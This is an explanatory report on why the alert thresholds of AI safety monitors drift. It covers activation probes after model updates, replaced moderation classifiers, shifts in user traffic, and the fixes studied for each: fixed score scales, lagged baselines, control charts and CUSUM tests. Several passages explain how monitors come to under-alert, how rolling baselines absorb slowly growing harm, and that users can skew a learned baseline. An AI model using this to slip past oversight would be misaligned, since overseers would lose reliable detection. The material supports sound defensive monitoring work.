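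An acceptable overall rate can also hide a problem with one kind of prompt. After the update from Phi-3 to Phi-3.5, the probe flagged only about 17% more harmless prompts overall, but it flagged 2.2 times as many prompts from a test set of safe questions that contain alarming words, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. After Mistral's change from base to chat model, a probe at one of the middle layers flagged 48% of these questions, up from 5%. The security firm in the earlier example would notice such a change long before the average user.

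The problem also affects small neural networks. When Shire and Kim used them in place of linear probes, the false-positive rate at least doubled in seven of the nine first-phase comparisons, compared with eight for the linear probes.

### The two-moment model

Shire and Kim call their calculation with shifted and stretched scores the two-moment model, after the statistical term for quantities such as the mean and the spread. If μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the values after it, the model moves each old score as follows:

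new score = μ₁ + (old score − μ₀) × σ₁ / σ₀

Because Shire and Kim start from real scores, they don't have to assume a bell curve.

Suppose the harmless scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with the threshold at 2.326, and an update raises the mean to 0.3 and the standard deviation to 1.2. A prompt now crosses the threshold if its old score was at least (2.326 − 0.3) / 1.2, or about 1.69, so the update has in effect lowered the threshold to 1.69 on the old scale. If the old scores followed a bell curve, the false-positive rate would rise from 1% to 4.6%. Allowing only for the change in the mean would give an estimate of 2.1%.

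For the second phase, the researchers recorded in advance how accurate they expected the two-moment model to be, and it met that standard with the 57 close matches out of 63 mentioned earlier. The first phase is a weaker test because they were explaining scores they already had, but it shows how much the spread matters. In 120 of the 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, the false-positive rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5. The two-moment model predicted the new rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 103 of those 120 cases, while predictions using only the mean were that close in 32. A 1% threshold is so far from the average score that a slightly wider spread puts many more prompts over it.

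The good fit suggests that these updates mostly shift and stretch the harmless scores, with little change in their order, which is why AUROC hardly changes. The fitted model doesn't explain why one update raises the scores and another lowers them.

### Fine-tuning for safety

One clue to the direction comes from an experiment in which Shire and Kim used LoRA to fine-tune the base version of Mistral 7B on three datasets. Alpaca contains general instructions, while HH-harmless and PKU-SafeRLHF teach a model to respond safely. They trained on each dataset for 25, 100 and 400 steps, keeping the amount of training the same across the three.

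After 25 steps of fine-tuning, the false-positive rate at a typical layer was off its 1% target by a factor of about 1.6 on Alpaca and about 10 on PKU-SafeRLHF. After 100 steps, those factors had fallen to about 1.4 and 4.6. Shire and Kim had predicted that the error would grow with more training, but it was largest at 25 steps in all three collections, so a short fine-tune was no safer than a long one in this experiment.

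The internal states suggest a reason for the gap. At layer 12, after 25 steps, the Alpaca training had moved the average harmless prompt by 29 units and PKU-SafeRLHF had moved it by 51 (one unit is one standard deviation of a single entry in the list of numbers). Both movements were almost at right angles to the probe's direction. The probe can register only the part of each movement along that direction, which is about −0.04 units for Alpaca and +2.1 for PKU-SafeRLHF. Safety training seems to push harmless prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. Shire and Kim offer this as an interpretation and have not shown that it is the cause.

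The HH-harmless runs did similar damage, but their training data overlapped with the test. The researchers had removed training examples that began with a test prompt, but later found other test prompts further into the conversations. By 400 steps, the model had trained on 763 of them. The result held when the researchers removed the overlapping items, and they found no overlap for PKU-SafeRLHF. PKU-SafeRLHF against Alpaca is therefore the cleaner comparison, though it rests on one training run for each dataset and amount of training, all from a single base model.

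### Why the two studies disagree

By Duan's criteria, none of the 18 comparisons in Shire and Kim's study has a stale probe. That includes the Mistral update that multiplied false alarms by 15 and the one that halved detection. Duan's own stale probes did get worse at ranking, but without false-positive rates at the old thresholds, it is unclear whether they raised too many alerts or too few.

The evidence on quantization has the same gap. Duan's results show that quantization hardly affects ranking, which makes a large change in the error rates less likely but does not rule one out. Shire and Kim describe an anonymous 2026 submission, *Frozen input-harm probes under compression*, in which a probe with a fixed threshold flagged fewer prompts after the model was pruned. The pruning set two of every four weights to zero. This is a different way to shrink a model, so the result is only a reason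 to measure the flag rate after quantization too.

The change in AUROC also varies between studies. In the nine fine-tunes by Shire and Kim, the median change was about −0.009, compared with −0.037 for LoRA in Duan's benchmark. Bakker and Louizos found larger falls after LoRA training on refusals, with standard probes losing 5 to 10 percentage points when averaged over layers. Shire and Kim say the difference in their own results is unexplained, because the models, data, tasks and amount of training all differ.

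The choice of layer may be part of the explanation. Shire and Kim's main figures come from the layer where each probe worked best before the update, while Duan pooled six layers. At other layers, Shire and Kim saw AUROC fall by as much as 0.106.

The position that a probe reads in the prompt may also matter. Duan's probes read the last token, while Shire and Kim's averaged over many. *Represented but misread* reports that probes from a base model carried over well to the finished model when they read the body of a text, but less well when they read the position where the model forms its answer, which is the last token in a chat-formatted prompt. When Shire and Kim repeated their second phase with probes that read the last position, one update lowered AUROC by 0.048, and the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 chat models caused under-alerting instead of over-alerting. They also reselected the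 layers for that run, so position may not be the only cause. Still, the same update can evidently produce opposite failures in two probes for the same task, so an operator can't assume that a published result for an update applies to a different probe.

Bakker and Louizos tried to make probes independent of any one model's coordinates. They choose a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors, and describe each new prompt by the angles between the model's internal state for that prompt and its internal states for the anchors. A second model can process the same anchors, so a probe trained on the angles can work on both. On average, probes moved to a different model kept at least 85% of their AUROC above chance, and anchored probes lost less than standard ones after updates. These results again mainly concern ranking, so a threshold set on one model's angles could be wrong for another's.

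### Early and late stages of training

Post-training turns a base model into a chat model in stages. Supervised fine-tuning on example answers usually comes first, often followed by training on preferences between answers and sometimes then by reinforcement learning. Most of the damage to a probe seems to happen at the first stage. In Shire and Kim's second phase, supervised fine-tuning of OLMo 2 multiplied the false-positive rate by 5.9, and each of the next two steps raised it by only about 5%. Two later steps in Tulu 3 lowered it by 22% and 10%. The comparison behind the 5.9 figure is not entirely fair, because the OLMo 2 base model received plain text and the fine-tuned model received the chat format.

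Shire and Kim describe two more anonymous submissions from October 2026 that found a similar pattern. *Fighting the drift* tested frozen probes at successive training stages of OLMo 3 and Qwen3 and compared them with new probes trained at each stage. Most of the gap between old and new probes appeared after supervised fine-tuning. *The base case* is closer to Shire and Kim's own work because it kept a threshold set for 5% false positives and measured the false-positive rate on later checkpoints. The rankings held up but the rate drifted, and it drifted less when the starting model had already been through post-training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) also reports a change at supervised fine-tuning, in a task unrelated to harmful requests. Across four checkpoints of OLMo 2, probe accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at that stage and then levelled off.

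This is fairly good news for companies that adjust a chat model they already run. The exception is the new version of Mistral's chat model, which cut detection in half. That release also changed some settings for how the model handles long texts, and Shire and Kim do not separate the effect of those settings from that of the new weights. But the same settings changed between the two versions of Mistral's base model, and the false-positive rate there stayed within about 1% of its old value. The chat training is therefore the more likely cause, although the two tests used different datasets and prompt formats.

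### How far the results carry

A company would normally train its probe on the chat model it serves. Most of the first phase starts from a base model instead, so eight out of nine is a poor estimate of how often a real update would cause trouble. The second phase is closer to practice, but three of its nine updates changed the prompt format as well as the weights, and both cases of over-alerting are among those three. Of the other six, only the Mistral update changed the false-positive rate by a factor of two or more.

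All the models in Shire and Kim's study have 9 billion parameters or fewer, and Duan's larger model has 7 billion. Tsatsos tested models with up to 32 billion but set no thresholds for a target false-positive rate. The researchers also trained their probes in the laboratory on public datasets, and Shire and Kim make no claim about deployed systems. A company with more varied training data, or with several probes that check one another, might see smaller effects. It might also see larger ones, because a single update can combine a new model, a new prompt format and a round of safety training.

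## When the scoring model is updated

A monitor's scores can also change while the monitored model stays the same, because someone has replaced the classifier that produces them. The new classifier is usually more accurate, but a threshold of 0.8 chosen for version 1 can give a very different false-positive rate under version 2. If a supplier runs the classifier, the operator may not know it has changed.

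### Why a better classifier gives different scores

Training pushes a classifier to score harmful cases above harmless ones and to fit the examples it sees. Neither goal fixes the false-positive rate at a given score, so a developer who changes the mix of examples, the labelling rules or the size of the model can shift the whole range of scores.

The mix of training examples is the easiest factor to work through. Suppose half of version 1's training messages were harmful, and the model gives a certain message a score of 0.8. If that score is an accurate probability, the odds that the message is harmful are 4 to 1. Because the training data held equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, the message's wording must be four times as common in harmful messages as in harmless ones.

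The developer then adds many harmless messages to cure false alarms, so that only a fifth of version 2's training data is harmful. For the same message, version 2 gives:

odds = 4 × (0.2 / 0.8) = 1, so score = 0.5

Each score is correct for the data its version was trained on, and both versions rank messages in the same order. But a forum that keeps its threshold at 0.8 now flags only messages whose wording is at least 16 times as common in harmful messages as in harmless ones. Version 1 would have scored such messages 0.94 or higher.

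An update that fixes false alarms is especially risky for operators who had already raised their threshold to reduce them. In *Updated attack score model* (2025), for example, the web-security company Cloudflare announced that it had deployed a new model to deal with false positives and told customers to expect some changes in their scores.

### The same text, scored twice

The clearest measurements come from Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores how toxic a text is, from 0 to 1. Publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). Jigsaw retrained the model without a changelog and gave users no way to stay on an old version. It announced some updates in an online group but said it could not announce them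 all.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on scores using RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 web passages, each split into an opening (the prompt) and a continuation. Perspective had scored the passages before September 2020, and the researchers submitted the same text again in February 2023. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, or from 22% of the set to 12%. Only 232 prompts rose from below 0.5 to above it.

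These figures probably exaggerate what a forum would have seen. The dataset was built with equal numbers of passages from each quarter of the old score range, although most web text is not toxic. The top quarter therefore probably contains many passages that the old version scored too high, and almost any retrained version would lower their scores.

Selection can't explain every drop in scores, however, because scores also fell for text that nobody had picked by score. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored text from UDDIA, a method for making a language model's output less toxic. For each prompt, UDDIA's developers had taken the highest score among 25 outputs, and the average of those scores fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within a few months of publication. The researchers found no announcement that would account for the drop.

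The size of the shift in scores also varied by category. It was largest for threats and severe toxicity and smallest for flirtation. A team with a threshold on each category would have needed a separate correction for each.

Old scores can easily end up being compared with new ones. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, kept the toxicity scores recorded when each model was added. When researchers rescored all 37 models with the current version of Perspective, 13 values and 24 positions in the ranking changed, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. The benchmark was only about six months old. A monitoring team makes the same mistake if it stores its reference set's scores, discards the text, and later compares those scores with fresh ones.

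Perspective's users will soon be unable to rescore text with it. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and offers no direct help with migration, so users will need to choose a new classifier and reset every threshold based on Perspective's scores. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text. A customer could run some of them through another classifier to see roughly how the two scales correspond, but the false-positive rate would still depend on the customer's own traffic.

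Hartmann and colleagues also point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a set with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts. If a text scoring 0.8 had an 80% chance of being toxic on that set, only about 4% of messages with that score would be toxic on a forum where 1% of all messages are.

### Thresholds in face recognition

Face-recognition algorithms score how similar two faces are, and engineers don't expect a threshold set for one algorithm to work for another. The US standards agency NIST tests these algorithms. Its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains that operators usually set the threshold to reach a chosen rate of false matches, and that the value needed depends on the developer, the algorithm and often the version. Some developers score from 0 to 1, others from 0 to 100 or from 300 to 10,000.

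*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a NIST scientist, compares the scores that several algorithms gave to two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2025 gave 0.4118, which is a strong match because fewer than one in two million comparisons between different people score that high. Another developer's algorithm from 2014 gave 0.562, which is a higher number but a failed match because about one in 500 such comparisons reach it. The talk also gives thresholds of 30.70 and 228.28 for two algorithms at the same nominal false-match rate of 0.003%.

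Even a single developer's scoring scale can change completely. Biometric Update's *Thales makes strong debut in NIST’s FRIF fingerprint biometrics benchmark* reports on two successive submissions by Innovatrics, in which the threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate went from 2,422,541 to 0.916. The article presents the lower threshold as part of a major gain, but the size of a threshold doesn't measure accuracy, and the developer may simply have changed the units.

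A change that large is easy to notice, because an operator who kept the old threshold would probably get no matches. An outdated threshold is harder to notice with content classifiers. Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service both report scores from 0 to 1, so an old threshold of 0.8 still looks sensible after an update.

### Notices and pinned versions

OpenAI warns about recalibration in a developer guide, and in the same guide tells customers to request a model called "omni-moderation-latest". A forum that requests this model gets each upgrade automatically.

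Published accuracy figures don't help the forum much. When OpenAI introduced this model in 2024, it reported a 42% improvement over the old one in a test of 40 languages, with gains in 98% of them and a 6.4-fold gain in Telugu. Like AUROC, the underlying measure uses no fixed threshold, so the forum can't use it to predict what share of posts will now score above 0.8. Because the gains were so uneven, that share could easily differ between Telugu and English posts.

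The service also returns a yes-or-no flag for each category. A forum that relies on the flags lets OpenAI choose the threshold, which OpenAI can adjust whenever the model changes. The forum then has no threshold of its own to go out of date, but it gives up control of its false-positive rate.

Some suppliers let customers pin a version, so that every request uses the same one. Google Cloud's *Set the filter version* describes the options for Model Armor, a service that screens prompts and answers for attacks and harmful content. Customers can name a version, such as v2, or use the default label, "Stable", which Google periodically moves to a newer version. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*, Google moved Stable to v3 in most regions on 18 September 2026, so customers using the label there got a new filter that day.

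A customer pinned to v2 avoided that change, but only for 90 days. Google will retire v2 on 17 December 2026 and then run any requests still pinned to it on the Stable version. Pinning gives a team time to measure the new version before having to switch. Google includes the version number in each response, so the team can record which version produced each verdict.

A scoring model can change while its version number stays the same. Google describes a named version as having fixed behaviour, but its *Model Armor filter version history* lists an upgrade to v3's filters for hate speech, harassment and other harmful content on 20 July 2026, eight weeks after v3 came out. v3 had not yet become Stable in most regions at that point, so versions may well stop changing once they become Stable. A cautious team would still keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it regularly, as Pozzobon and colleagues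 recommend for benchmarks.

Staying on an old version also has risks. Google says its November 2026 update to v4 catches more jailbreaks and more indirect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Grother lists using old algorithms as a risk and urges operators to update regularly. In the Lennon comparison, both algorithms from 2014 failed to match the photographs, while the ones from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly.

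### Language models as judges

When a general language model does the scoring, its verdicts depend on both the model and the prompt that tells it what to look for. Suppose the prompt asks whether a conversation "helps with a cyberattack", and after a missed attack, an engineer changes this to "could help with a cyberattack". The model may now flag many of the security firm's legitimate questions, even if the team has pinned the model version. The team therefore has to version the prompt as well, along with any policy text it includes and the code that turns the model's answer into an alert.

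Many judges output only yes or no, so there is no numeric threshold to reset. The prompt's wording in effect sets the threshold, and a new model may apply a phrase such as "clearly harmful" more strictly than the old one did. The team can rewrite the prompt until the false-positive rate is right again, but the new wording may also change which cases the judge flags. The team can also run the judge several times on each case and set a threshold on the number of yes answers. This gives finer control if the answers vary, but each extra run adds to the cost.

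Replacing the judge in a cascade affects only the prompts that the probe, which uses less compute, passes to it. However, the probe's scores were inconclusive for these prompts, and the team will have chosen the probe's two thresholds with a particular judge in mind.

Perspective's history shows that a supplier's unannounced update can greatly reduce the share of texts that score above a threshold. But Perspective is a classifier trained for one task, so its figures are a poor guide to how much an update would change a judge's verdicts.

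### Requesting a rate instead of a score

An operator can store the rate it wants and look up the matching threshold for each new version of the model. Wikipedia's volunteers have used a system called ORES, which scores edits by how likely they are to be damaging. *ORES* (2019), a paper about the system, describes how the ORES team worked with the developers of an edit-review tool to set the score that should trigger a review, then automated the search after several rounds. The tool can now request the threshold that flags the fewest edits while catching at least 75% of damaging ones, and the system returns a number, such as 0.32, for the current model. The tool's developers have no new work to do when the model changes.

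Wikimedia's earlier post, *More/better model information and "threshold optimizations"* (2017), shows why copying a threshold into a tool's settings is risky. In its example of the existing system, a threshold of 0.148 catches 91% of damaging edits. In its example of the replacement, almost the same threshold catches 84%, and the threshold for catching 90% is 0.093. The post does not explain the difference, which could come from a retrained model or new test data. Either way, a tool still set to 0.148 would have been relying on an outdated figure.

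The ORES team needs labelled examples of damaging edits to find the threshold for a given detection rate. Teams monitoring for new kinds of attack rarely have enough labelled examples of those attacks to do the same.

### Berlin's fixed score scale

Berlin proposes a method that needs only harmless cases and leaves the operator's threshold unchanged. The developer converts each release's raw scores to a fixed scale on which each number corresponds to a false-positive rate. A threshold of 0.1 means 10%, 0.3 means 1%, 0.5 means 0.1%, 0.7 means 0.01% and 0.85 means 0.001%. Between these points, the scale follows the logarithm of the rate, so a raw score that 0.3% of harmless cases reach becomes about 0.40.

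For each new release, the developer repeats the following steps:

1. Run the new model on a large set of harmless cases and sort the raw scores.
2. Label each score with the share of harmless cases expected to reach it. Among 50,000 cases, the 50th-highest score gets a label of about 0.1%. (Berlin applies a small correction for having picked the score by its rank, which changes this label by only about 0.6% of its value.)
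3. Fit a curve through these points that never reverses direction. It gives a raw score for any false-positive rate, including rates that fall between two cases.
4. Take about 10,000 rates, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. For each one, read the raw score from the curve and the matching number from the fixed scale.
5. Fit a second curve through these pairs, which converts raw scores to the fixed scale, and ship it with the model.

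Only the second curve runs in production, and its file stayed under 200 kilobytes even when Berlin used 10 million harmless cases.

Suppose that 0.1% of harmless conversations reach a raw score of 0.82 in one release and 0.64 in the next. The first release's curve converts 0.82 to 0.5, and the second's converts 0.64 to 0.5. Operators who block at 0.5 therefore don't need to change their setting, and the hypothetical service with 1,000,000 conversations a day would wrongly block about 1,000 of them under either release.

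Berlin tested the method on a public dataset of 284,807 credit-card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. Berlin trained a simple fraud detector on 30% of the data, then used 59,706 legitimate transactions to fit the scale and another 139,315 to check it.

| Threshold on the fixed scale | Raw score | Intended false-positive rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0008 | 10% | 10.053% |
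| 0.30 | 0.0036 | 1% | 1.023% |
| 0.50 | 0.0207 | 0.1% | 0.1005% |
| 0.70 | 0.9993 | 0.01% | 0.0093% |

The raw scores would be almost useless to an operator because the threshold jumps from 0.02 to 0.9993 between the last two rows. On the fixed scale, the measured rate was within 2.3% of the intended rate when the intended rate was 0.1% or higher, and within 7.2% when it was 0.01%.

The 7.2% error amounts to one transaction, since 13 crossed the threshold instead of about 14. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.016%. The 0.5% error at the 0.1% rate was partly luck, because only about 60 of the transactions used for fitting were above that threshold. By Berlin's rule for sample sizes, an error of up to about 25% would have been unremarkable.

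Berlin writes that 24 of the transactions used for fitting share the highest score, which is hard to reconcile with the last row of the table. If they do, any threshold that flags one of them flags all 24, and the lowest possible rate above zero on that set is 0.04%. But the paper reports a rate of 0.01% on the same set.

### What the fixed scale leaves open

The scale fixes the false-positive rate but not the detection rate. Berlin's detector caught 83% of the fraud at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A later release that caught only 40% would still have a threshold of 0.5 and the same rate of false alarms, so its users would see nothing wrong with the scores. Berlin treats detection as a separate decision, made before release by comparing candidate models at the same false-positive rate.

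The test also covers only one detector, so it doesn't show whether the scale stays steady from one release to the next. It probably does, since the developer refits the scale from scratch each time. A new release could still introduce a problem that the old one lacked, such as many tied scores. Berlin chose the simple detector partly because a more complex one based on decision trees bunched its highest scores together at a rate of about 0.1%. A language model that gives only a few round ratings would cause the same problem.

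An overall rate can also hide large differences between groups of users. In NIST's example, a face-recognition algorithm with one fixed threshold had a false-positive rate about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for European women. The database held about three times as many East Asian women as European women, which raises the chance of a false match, but not by nearly enough to explain the gap. A new release could keep the overall rate at 0.1% and still move most of the false alarms from one group to another.

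This matters especially when a supplier fits the scale for many customers at once. The promised 0.1% then applies to the supplier's mix of harmless cases, so a customer such as the security firm could see a much higher rate. Berlin also acknowledges that if legitimate users change their behaviour, the actual false-positive rate changes at every point on the scale.

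## When the traffic changes, and baselines that update themselves

A monitor's false-positive rate is an average over everyone who uses the service, so a new group of users can change it. Suppose the coding assistant's monitor flags 1% of harmless conversations with web developers but 20% of those with the security firm from the earlier example. Once the firm produces 5% of the traffic, the overall rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%, or 1.95%, nearly double what it was before the firm became a customer.

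### Thresholds on unfamiliar traffic

Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and applied them to harmless prompts from real users. Their main detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of one real-user collection, depending on which of four language models it was monitoring. Chance error from setting a threshold on only 200 prompts would rarely push the rate above about 9%. On a second collection, WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5% of the prompts. Thresholds carried over better between the two real-user collections than from Dolly to either of them.

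A threshold set on real traffic can still go stale. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) used about a million WildChat messages from 56 weeks to test monitors that look for groups of accounts with unusually similar queries, a possible sign that someone is using many accounts to copy a model. Each monitor gives one result for a set of accounts over a week, so a 1% false-positive rate means about one false alarm in every 100 normal weeks. Thresholds set on the early weeks fired on 12% of later normal weeks. Khilar found that the later weeks contained more extreme individual users than any week used to set the thresholds, and that the traffic as a whole had drifted far from any fixed reference.

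A textbook shortcut, building artificial normal weeks from randomly drawn past accounts, also failed because it breaks up the clusters and trends that real users form. Keeping past weeks whole and comparing each one with the traffic from the four weeks before it worked. Khilar calls this a lagged reference. With thresholds set this way, one test had a false-positive rate of 0.7%. That test scores a ratio within a single group of accounts, so changes in overall traffic and in the number of accounts largely cancel out. The other tests had false-positive rates of 2.9% to 14.2%, so most of them still raised too many false alarms even with a fresher baseline. All these figures are rough because there were only 24 test weeks. Even a monitor with no false alarms in that time could have an underlying false-positive rate of about 12%.

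New tasks can have the same effect as new users. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested a detector that guards an email agent against malicious instructions hidden in stored messages. An agent that copies such an instruction into its reply can pass it on to the next agent, so the detector flags replies whose text closely overlaps with the stored messages. Xiao set a threshold for each of two language models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, that allowed at most three false alerts on 192 legitimate replies, and neither model's replies triggered a false alert.

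Xiao then gave the models additional legitimate tasks of the same four kinds: acknowledging a message, quoting one, paraphrasing one and reusing one as a template. The requests had new wording and the stored messages had new formats. At the same thresholds, the detector flagged 15 of Luna's 192 replies (8%) and 69 of Sol's (36%).

The zero offers limited reassurance. Xiao's rule puts the threshold just above the fourth-highest score, so three replies should normally cross it. If none do, the four highest scores must be tied. Xiao also can't tell whether the new wording or the new formats caused the false alerts, because both changed together. Half the tasks involved deliberate copying, which is the hardest case for this kind of detector, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary email. In an earlier round that reused the same request templates, the recalibrated threshold produced no false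 alerts on new replies.

### Two cases from the pandemic

Much larger changes in traffic came in early 2020, when Covid-19 altered how people shopped and who was in hospital. FICO, a US credit-scoring company, supplies banks with software that detects card fraud. Reuters' *When the AI goes haywire, bring on the humans* (2022) reports that the software treated the surge in online shopping as a sign of more fraud.

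The software scores each transaction from 1 to 999. Online purchases had included more fraud, so they tended to score higher, and large numbers of legitimate ones now crossed the threshold. FICO's team of 20 analysts learned of the problem from an automatic alert about unusual buying. Shopping habits were changing too fast to rebuild the model, so FICO advised its US clients to act only on scores above 900 instead of 850. This spared them from reviewing 67% of the legitimate transactions above the old threshold, FICO told Reuters. It also said that US clients caught 25% more of total fraud in the first six months of the pandemic than they would have expected. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how much fraud scored between 850 and 900, the range banks stopped acting on when they raised the threshold.

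Hospitals had a similar problem with the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates a patient's chance of developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) within six hours. *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* explains that the model gives a score from 0 to 100 and that the University of Michigan's hospital set its alert threshold at 6. Three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many.

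Wong, Cao and colleagues later counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021). They used a threshold of 6 throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day. Between three weeks before the first Covid-19 cases and three weeks after, the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

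The hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but this explains at most part of the increase. Even if none of the patients who left had alerts, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be only 14%. The rest of the increase must have come from new patients with high scores, or from higher scores among those who stayed.

Wong and colleagues did not assess the model's accuracy, so they don't say how many of the extra alerts were false. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), however, describe the Michigan alerts as spurious in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, and say the pandemic had fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who led the committee responsible for the hospital's clinical AI, is an author of both papers.

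If Finlayson and colleagues are right, a higher threshold would not have been enough at Michigan. It would have reduced the alerts, but fever would still have been a poorer guide to which patients had bacterial sepsis. FICO's model apparently still ranked transactions well enough for a new threshold to help. The Michigan hospital stopped all the alerts, including any correct ones.

Epic has since updated its model, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluates the new version on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, but performance varied widely between institutions and the model still produced many false alerts. The study recommends that each hospital validate the model on its own patients.

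### Rolling baselines and slow growth

If traffic keeps changing, a rolling baseline can keep the measure of normal up to date by using only recent data, such as the previous four weeks. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) recommends a rolling window for long deployments in which harmless traffic drifts, but its experiments do not establish how well this works when the drift is gradual.

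A rolling baseline can also absorb the change that it should reveal. Suppose a team tracks the harm rate, the share of conversations that reviewers confirm as harmful. An alarm fires when the week's rate is at least 10% above the mean of the previous four weeks. The harm rate then starts to grow by 1% a week. If this week's rate is 1, the mean of the previous four is:

(1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + 1/1.01³ + 1/1.01⁴) / 4 ≈ 0.9755

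This week's rate is about 2.5% above the mean (1/0.9755 ≈ 1.025). Next week the rate and the mean will both be 1% higher, so the gap will still be 2.5%. The alarm never fires, yet the harm rate is 68% higher after a year and doubles in about 70 weeks (ln 2 / ln 1.01 = 69.7).

Steady growth below about 3.9% a week is too slow to trigger this alarm on its own, even though it could double the rate every 19 weeks. A more sensitive alarm is hardly practical. If the harm rate normally varies from week to week with a standard deviation of 5%, an alarm set at 2% above the rolling mean would go off in more than a third of ordinary weeks. Random variation would also set off the 10% alarm in about one week in 25 when the rate is stable and one in ten during the 1% growth, but the team could easily dismiss each of those alarms as a brief spike.

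A fixed baseline avoids this problem because it doesn't move. A lagged baseline moves with the traffic but leaves a gap between the baseline weeks and the current one. (Khilar's lagged reference has no such gap, so it counts as a rolling baseline here.) The table compares fixed, rolling and lagged baselines with the same 10% alarm, ignoring random variation. The fixed baseline comes from before the change, and the lagged one uses data from 13 to 16 weeks earlier.

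| Change in the harm rate | Fixed baseline | Rolling baseline | Lagged baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps by 30% and stays there | Alarm every week until someone resets it | Alarm for 3 weeks | Alarm for 15 weeks |
| Grows by 1% a week | Alarm from week 10 | No alarm | Alarm from week 10 |
| Grows by 0.5% a week | Alarm from week 20 | No alarm | No alarm |

The fixed baseline catches every change, but it keeps raising alarms about a permanent change that the team has already investigated and accepted. The rolling baseline treats the jump as normal after three weeks, whether or not anyone has investigated it. The lagged baseline leaves more time to investigate and catches slower growth than the rolling baseline does, but it can still miss growth of 0.5% a week. At that pace, the gap settles with the rate 7.5% above the lagged baseline, and the rate doubles in 139 weeks without an alarm.

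A baseline from the same weeks of the previous year is useful for seasonal traffic, such as traffic to a homework assistant that students stop using every summer. It removes the seasonal swing from the comparison, but everything else that has changed over the year counts as a departure from normal.

Teams may also let the monitor's threshold follow the traffic, which can hide a large increase in harm. Suppose the team running the hypothetical service with 1,000,000 conversations a day has no time to label examples, so it continually resets the threshold to flag the highest-scoring 1% of conversations. With the bell curves used earlier, the monitor catches 74% of the 1,000 harmful conversations each day. If harmful conversations rise to 10,000 a day, the threshold rises too, and the monitor catches only 63% of them. The service still gets 10,000 alerts a day, so a chart of alert counts would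 not show the increase, though reviewers would probably notice that far more of their alerts were correct.

People who produce the traffic can also influence any baseline that learns from it.

A more cautious system updates its baseline only after a check. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes one for safety classifiers that use probes. When an alarm fires, the deployer records the new mix of traffic, labels examples from it and prepares an update to the probes. The deployer accepts the update only if, on held-out examples from the new mix, the detection rate and the share of harmless cases blocked stay within set tolerances of their values before the drift. The new mix then becomes the reference. This protects against slow decline only if the values used for comparison stay fixed. If each update could lower the detection rate by two percentage points from the previous one, five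 updates could lower it by ten.

### Control charts

Quality-control engineers have long used charts to tell an unusual reading from ordinary variation. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) explains how to apply the simplest of these, the Shewhart control chart, to medical AI. The team measures the mean and standard deviation before deployment, then sets limits, typically three standard deviations above and below the mean. A reading outside the limits raises an alarm.

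If the readings follow a bell curve, 99.73% of normal ones fall inside the limits, so a false alarm occurs about once every 370 readings. That is about every seven years for weekly readings and every 15 days for hourly ones.

Suppose reviewers normally confirm 100 harmful conversations per million, with a standard deviation of 5 from week to week, and the alert limits are 85 and 115. A jump to 130 would almost certainly cross the upper limit in the first week. If the rate instead grows by 1% a week, the expected reading doesn't cross the limit until week 15. A lasting rise to 105 is even harder to catch. The reading has only a 2.3% chance of exceeding 115 in any one week, so the team would wait an average of 44 weeks for an alarm.

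The chart checks each reading separately, so ten slightly high weeks in a row count for no more than one. A simple improvement is to use an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), an average of past readings that gives more weight to recent ones. The averaging smooths out random variation, so the limits can be closer to the mean.

### Cumulative-sum tests

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses until they amount to something. Page proposed it in 1954. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) gives the usual formula:

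U_i = max(0, U_(i−1) + X_i − μ₀ − K)

Here X_i is the latest reading, μ₀ is the normal value, and K is a small allowance, or slack, for ordinary variation. The sum U starts at 0, and an alarm fires when U passes a chosen limit. U can't fall below 0, so a run of low readings doesn't cancel out a later rise. A second sum can track falls in the same way, which helps with under-alerting.

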